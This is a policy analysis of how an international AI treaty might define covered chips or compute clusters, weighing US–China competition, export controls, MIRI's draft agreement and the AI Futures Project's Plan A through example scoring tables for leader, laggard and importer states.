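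Negotiators could try to settle the disagreement with a formula that raises China's quota if its chip production grows. Each side might accept it, since each expects the formula to work in its favour. But the formula would also reward China for building as many chips as possible before the next count, which conflicts with the treaty's aim of limiting AI computing.

Beliefs about AI also affect the timing. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over whether recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, could soon give the leading country a decisive advantage. A US government that believed this would be reluctant to freeze anything before it had that advantage, and China would have good reason to want an agreement sooner. If the effects are more gradual, both governments can wait to see how Chinese production turns out.

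Officials and executives have sounded more confident in public than the forecasts justify. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees in September that the company was closing the gap through new chip designs. Chinese state media have been more cautious. Global Times quoted Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, who expected the gap between the best American and Chinese models to last "for quite some time".

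### Official Chinese positions and the 2026 summits

China's official objections to export controls are mostly about trade. On 17 November 2026, the day after Washington announced new limits on rented computing, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said it firmly opposed them. The ministry argued that the limits interfered with normal cooperation between Chinese and foreign companies and disrupted global supply chains, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), the Global Times article that quotes Xiang.

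Chinese leaders have stressed equal access in international AI governance. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for all countries to have equal rights to develop AI and opposed using technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Neither proposal includes a performance threshold for chips. A quota of 8% would be hard to reconcile with the language of equal rights, but a single per-chip threshold for everyone could be compatible with it, especially if the threshold exempted Huawei in practice.

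Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In Washington they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

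The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November came three days after the United States announced its rule on rented computing. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This goes further than a commitment of November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

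These agreements concern how the two countries use AI and talk about accidents. They don't require either country to reveal how many chips it owns, and they don't affect who is ahead. A chip threshold would do both, so the summits are only modest evidence that the two governments could agree on one. The summits do give both governments officials who could discuss a threshold if their leaders wanted them to. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng interviewed in Shenzhen, thought both sides might start with easier subjects such as farm trade to build trust.

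The H200 arrangement is the closest the two governments have come to negotiating over a chip threshold. It followed a summit and led to a new threshold in American rules. But American officials based that threshold on American products, and China responded with its own import limits.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. The United States may tighten its controls further in the meantime. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said on 29 November that it would do so if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

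### Keeping the lead or keeping China dependent

Some Americans want the United States to secure its lead before negotiating. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the maker of the Claude models, argues that the United States could gain a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing gaps in its export controls and stopping Chinese developers from copying the abilities of American models. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety but expects them to go best when the United States has a large advantage. In a close race, it argues, companies would feel pressure to skip safety measures and governments would hesitate to require them. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from tighter controls.

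According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and like-minded officials believe that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down too. Export controls would slow China without its consent.

It is less clear how a large lead would produce Chinese consent. A government with a twelfth of its rival's computing may see any common threshold as a way to keep it behind, and a country that feels secure in its lead has less reason to open its data centres to inspectors. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) criticises the belief in Washington that the United States can "lock in" its advantage.

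The opposing camp wants to sell chips to China so that it continues to depend on them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November, said in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest, but others make the case too. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the controls have pushed Chinese companies to build an industry beyond Western influence, and that conditional sales might preserve some leverage. When the Bureau of Industry and Security opened the way for H200 sales, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said the sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem".

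China's dependence on American chips could be useful in a treaty. The United States could threaten to stop supplying China if China broke the agreement, as it could with Malaysia. Licensed sales also leave records of how many chips each company received, which would help inspectors check China's declaration. For Huawei's Ascend chips, inspectors would have to rely on Chinese factory records.

China kept out American chips in 2026, which weakens the argument that selling it chips would make it dependent on them. Supporters of sales could reply that Beijing learned from the export controls not to rely on American suppliers. Anthropic points out that China's main programmes to build a chip industry began years before the controls. Both claims are plausible, since the controls may have sped up an existing policy.

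The effect of more American sales depends heavily on how Beijing would react. If it would support Huawei just as strongly either way, selling H200s would narrow the gap and give Washington very little influence. If the sales took customers and revenue from Huawei, more of China's computing in 2030 would run on American chips, and a threat to cut off supply would be more effective.

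## How draft AI treaties set the line and whom it would bind

Researchers and campaigners, not governments, wrote the published drafts of an AI treaty. The drafts are good evidence of how people who have thought hard about verification would define a covered chip, but weak evidence of what the United States, China or Malaysia would sign. Most limit total computing or the size of training runs and have no per-chip threshold like 4,800 TPP.

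### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the institute published in November 2025. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people, possibly for decades. States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. The chip rules serve to enforce these limits.

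The draft loosely defines AI chips as specialised circuits designed mainly for AI, plus any other hardware that can be effectively repurposed for it, and leaves the precise definition to a future annex. The drafters see no "bright line" between AI chips and other chips, so they rely on the size of the cluster. A set of AI chips is covered if it exceeds 16 H100s in either computing capacity (253,184 TPP) or memory (1,280 gigabytes). The capacity limit is about 2 percent of the 12 million TPP that the United States allows for rented computing. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if they work on the same task, or if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second.

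The drafters chose a limit of 16 H100s partly because of how long an illegal training run would take. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own them. Inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but clusters of fewer than 100 would be hard to find, and a limit below 16 would be even harder to enforce. The drafters accept that they might need to lower it to 8 despite this. None of these reasons depends on which country owns the chips, so the limit is arguably neutral.

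The memory test is less neutral. The table uses commonly quoted memory sizes to show how many identical chips would put a cluster over each limit.

| Chip | Chips needed by capacity | Chips needed by memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 17 | 17 |
| Nvidia B300 | 5 | 5 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2 | 5 |
| Nvidia H20 | 107 | 14 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (gaming card) | 38 | 41 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 21 | 11 |
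| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 32 | 9 |

If only computing capacity counted, a Chinese company could keep 31 Ascend 950DTs outside the agreement. The memory test reduces this to eight, because Huawei's chip has a lot of memory for its speed. An American company could keep four B300s under either test. The drafters included the memory test to stop people from training a model across many small unregistered clusters, not to target Huawei. The difference matters only for small owners, because large data centres exceed both limits many times over.

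Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would have to find its covered clusters, put them in declared facilities open to inspectors, and submit a register of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

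The leading state would have the most to declare, but most of its computing is in large data centres that foreign intelligence agencies probably already know about. A state without an accelerator industry would declare far less, but a larger share of its computing may be in universities and small companies, and two Rubin chips would put any one of these over the limit.

China would probably find other clauses harder to accept. The draft restricts research on making AI chips and on designing faster or more efficient ones. It is unclear whether this would stop a country from catching up with chips that a rival already makes. If it did, Huawei might never be allowed to design its own equivalent of a B300. The agreement's governing council could also limit the world's production of AI chips to replacements and modest growth, which would favor a state that already has plenty. The United States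 would give up a lot in return, since it could no longer use its chips to train better models. The drafters list the loss of the American lead in AI technology as one of the plan's drawbacks.

The United States and China would be the first members of that council and could add others. Its decisions would need consensus, and each member could veto actions by the agreement's technical body. Every training run above 10²² operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A Brazilian university would therefore need approval from both countries' inspectors to train a modest model on 16 H100s for more than a week, while Brazil would have no say over training in Virginia or Inner Mongolia.

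Other states would get access to chips in return. The technical body would normally approve sales of AI chips between parties and refuse sales to non-parties. Even ordinary chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology could go to non-parties only with permission, so staying out could harm much more of a country's economy than its AI industry.

Chipmaking equipment would be harder to obtain, because every transfer would need the council's consensus. China could block ASML from selling a scanner to Intel, and the United States could block one Chinese company from selling a machine to another. The draft is stricter about equipment because a factory keeps producing for many years, while a chip is useful for only a few. But equipment is what China currently needs most, so the draft's main incentive is worth less to China than to Malaysia.

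Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly sign a treaty as a state alongside China. The drafters suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Leaving the definition to a technical body

One of the drafters has acknowledged that the draft largely leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to the future technical body. This approach has a precedent in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not spell out how inspections work and left each country to settle the details separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chips also change too quickly for a definition in the treaty text to stay current.

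The definition matters less under the aggregate limit than it would under a per-chip threshold. A 14,900-TPP chip designed to stay just below a threshold of 15,000 would gain nothing, because it would count towards the total almost as much as an H100.

The definition of an AI chip would still affect which clusters the treaty covers. If general-purpose server processors counted, 221 of AMD's EPYC 9965s would make a covered cluster, and many ordinary companies run more than that. The draft gives "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster, although Japan's Fugaku has no accelerators. If gaming cards counted, 38 RTX 5090s would be enough, and a film-effects studio might well own that many. China could try to use the definition to exempt its own chips. If an AI chip had to have at least 15,000 TPP, none of Huawei's present chips would count towards a cluster's total.

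A state can't register its AI chips until it knows which chips count, so governments would have to agree on a definition before signing or within the 120-day deadline. After that, the technical body could propose changes, but the United States and China could each veto them. The body's director could change the size of a covered cluster for 30 days in an emergency, but the definition of an AI chip is not listed among the things the director may change this way.

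A technical body helps governments agree on later revisions to the threshold, when they can't easily predict whom a change will favour. It mostly postpones the dispute over the initial definition, because both governments already know which of their chips each definition would cover.

Technical reports on verification also tend to leave the question open. For simplicity, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* borrows the American export criteria, which cover chips based on their total performance, performance density, or marketing for data-centre use. It leaves a full analysis of which chips to count to future work. Borrowing these criteria would be awkward in a treaty. If the treaty followed American law as it changed, the United States could alter China's obligations by amending its own rules. A company could also escape the marketing criterion by advertising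 a chip differently.

*How to Catch a GPU* is meant to work for any threshold and any type of accelerator, and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists what an international body would have to settle, including which chips are relevant to AI, whether to exempt consumer graphics cards, and what counts as a data centre. These limits are sensible for engineering papers, but they leave out what governments would argue about most.

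### Plan A and pacing the United States first

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to move nearly all AI chips into data centres that each side can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who contributed to the scenario, reports an estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, so the missing 1.5% would be about 225,000.

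The plan mainly covers high-powered AI chips and leaves out phones and laptops. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, too many for anyone to use secretly. If production of consumer devices were on track to roughly double, governments might have to limit it or make manufacturers redesign their chips. Much of that burden would fall on Asian electronics makers.

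According to the same post, a device costing less than $40,000, roughly the price of an H100, does not contain this type of chip. But price would make a poor treaty threshold because Huawei's accelerators commonly sell for less.

Plan A deals with inequality by putting both countries under a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, which they raise together. China would accept because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Other countries would be observers with little voting power. In return, they would get data centres on their territory, access to the resulting AI and a share of the wealth it creates. The forecasters expect that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power.

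*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, doubts that China would see itself as losing, given its lead in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. One of the plan's authors replied that whichever side is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would become more interested if China caught up. Even if so, both governments must want a deal at the same time, and each may expect to be ahead.

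The review also objects to the plan's mutual deterrence, in which either country could disable the other's AI computing but would lose its own as well. The country whose economy depended less on AI chips would lose less. At present that would be China, so the arrangement would give the lagging state some extra bargaining power.

The AI Futures Project has also proposed that the United States start alone. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that leading American companies spend at least 70% of their computing on serving outside customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving about 5% for building more capable models. The paper puts the American lead at roughly four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. The United States could speed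 up again if China came close.

With these percentages, no one has to decide which chips to count, because an auditor would look at how a company divides its computing. They would be less fair in a treaty. If every state in the earlier three-state example could use 5% of its computing to improve its models, the leader would have about 164,000 H100-equivalents for this, the laggard 40,000 and the importer 3,300. The leader would keep its four-to-one advantage over the laggard. An international version would also take longer to set up because the two governments would have to agree on auditors. Without preparation, they might have to switch off most of their chips for a while.

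### Proposals that regulate training or imports

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed at the end of their 2025 review, would require oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. A network of national AI safety institutes would conduct audits and could pause projects. The threshold would treat strong and weak chips alike, because 10²⁵ operations is the same amount of computation on B300s as on Ascends. Importing states that train no large models would have few duties, although those without a safety institute might also have little influence. But inspectors would still need to know where the chips are to be sure that nobody is secretly training a model above the threshold, so governments would still have to agree on which chips to count.

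*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its AI regulation. This would give Brazil or Thailand a strong incentive to comply, but China a much weaker one. It also suggests that the United States and its allies could train frontier models in a joint project, which would leave China subject to the rules but excluded from the most important work.

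The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues starts from the idea that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can check each other's compliance. It makes a pessimistic assumption about training across scattered sites, so either the threshold for single sites has to be low or inspectors have to treat linked sites as one. A low threshold means more inspections in every country, including those that have never trained a large model.

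### The three-state example with an aggregate threshold

In the earlier example, the leading state had 3.3 million H100-equivalents, the lagging state 795,000 and the importer 66,000. An aggregate threshold depends on how large each data centre is, so the example needs another made-up assumption. Suppose each state's computing is spread across sites like this:

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Leader | Laggard | Importer |
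|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 25% | 65% | 60% |
| 758 to 10,000 | 4% | 30% | 30% |
| 16 to 758 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For each state, the next table gives the share of its own computing that a threshold would cover, the share of the other two states' computing, and the earlier score (others' share minus 0.6 times own share). A threshold of 758 is equivalent to the American limit of 12 million TPP.

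| Threshold (H100-equivalents per site) | Leader | Laggard | Importer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% / 100% (0.40) | 100% / 100% (0.40) | 100% / 100% (0.40) |
| 758 | 99% / 95% (0.35) | 95% / 99% (0.42) | 90% / 98% (0.44) |
| 10,000 | 95% / 65% (0.08) | 65% / 94% (0.55) | 60% / 89% (0.53) |
| 100,000 | 70% / 0% (−0.42) | 0% / 69% (0.69) | 0% / 56% (0.56) |

The leader still wants the lowest threshold and the other two still want the highest, but a compromise is now much easier. Under a per-chip threshold, moving from 4,800 to 10,000 TPP reduced the treaty's value to the leader by 0.24, and moving to 15,000 made it worse for the leader than no treaty. Under a data-centre threshold, moving from 16 to 758 reduces that value by only 0.05. Data centres also come in almost every size, so negotiators could choose 2,000 or 5,000 and get different results, which was rarely possible with a per-chip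 threshold.

The leader gains most from the switch, because weak chips now count, and the laggard loses its best outcome, the per-chip threshold of 15,000.

A determined state could still divide its data centres to stay below the threshold. If the threshold were 10,000, the laggard could fit all its computing into 80 sites just under the limit, and the leader's score would fall from 0.08 to −0.52. The laggard would need about 1,050 sites to stay below a threshold of 758, and nearly 50,000 to stay below 16. The leader would therefore have good reason to insist on a low threshold, a strict rule for linked sites and a definition of AI chips that includes weak ones.

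### Other clauses that could narrow the conflict

A threshold that joins several measures with "or" is harder to design around than one that joins them with "and", as the American rule of 2022 did, because a chip must fall below every limit to escape. This currently favours the leader, since Huawei's chips have more memory for their speed and fewer of them would be needed to reach the memory limit. China would lose most, and could fairly argue that the memory test overstates what its chips can do. Each added measure also gives negotiators another number to dispute.

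A threshold tied to the current frontier, such as the 40% of the best chip's TPP considered earlier, favours the laggard and, before long, importers with older chips, while the leader can no longer track the chips of either. A more serious problem for everyone who wants the treaty to work is that the threshold would rise even as training came to need less computation. The institute's draft cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given model to a third each year. If the best chip doubled in speed over two years, the threshold would double while the computation needed fell to a ninth, so a chip just below the threshold would be 18 times as useful for training. To keep up with the algorithms, the draft's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below 2 in the same period, which is why the draft would also restrict research.

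Delaying some duties could make it easier for states that are behind to sign. The institute's draft discusses a version in which states would declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those with more than 10,000 within another thirty days. In the example, only the leader would have anything to declare in the first ten days. The others would gain time to prepare, but the drafters worry that they would also gain time to hide chips.

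Longer delays have worked in other treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, which gave developing countries ten extra years to comply with some of its limits. China would presumably ask for similar treatment, but ten years is several generations of chips, and no American government is likely to wait that long. Slowing the United States first amounts to a delay for China with no end date. Supporters of this approach accept that only because Washington could call it off.

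Guaranteeing computing power to states that accept coverage mainly benefits importers. If the example's importer received the equivalent of 5% of what the other two own, it would get about 203,000 H100-equivalents, three times its present stock. The leader would bear most of the cost and give up some of its power to threaten a cut-off. Importers would have to check how firm the guarantee is. Under the institute's draft, sales between parties normally receive approval, but nobody promises to supply a particular number of chips, and the council could limit production. Importers would probably want a stated quantity, delivered before inspectors arrive.

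States that host parts of the chip supply chain could demand more. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting…* suggests they trade chips for access to frontier AI, and threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States refuses. By the essay's own account, this is far outside what governments now consider. The Netherlands or South Korea could perhaps make such a threat, at great risk to their alliances.

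The rule for revising the threshold may matter as much as its initial value. When both the United States and China have a veto, whichever state prefers the existing threshold can keep it. If the states in the example started at 758, the leader would block any increase and the laggard would block any reduction. The importer would have no vote, although the draft lets the council invite other states to join its discussions.

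A majority vote would be worse for the leader. The laggard and the importer both score higher at 10,000 than at 758, and higher still at 100,000, so they could outvote the leader until it was better off leaving. In Plan A, a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout" in effect decides which training practices to ban. The critical review argues that this is hardly a procedure at all, that any proper rule acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing, and that neither government would probably let other countries cast the deciding vote.
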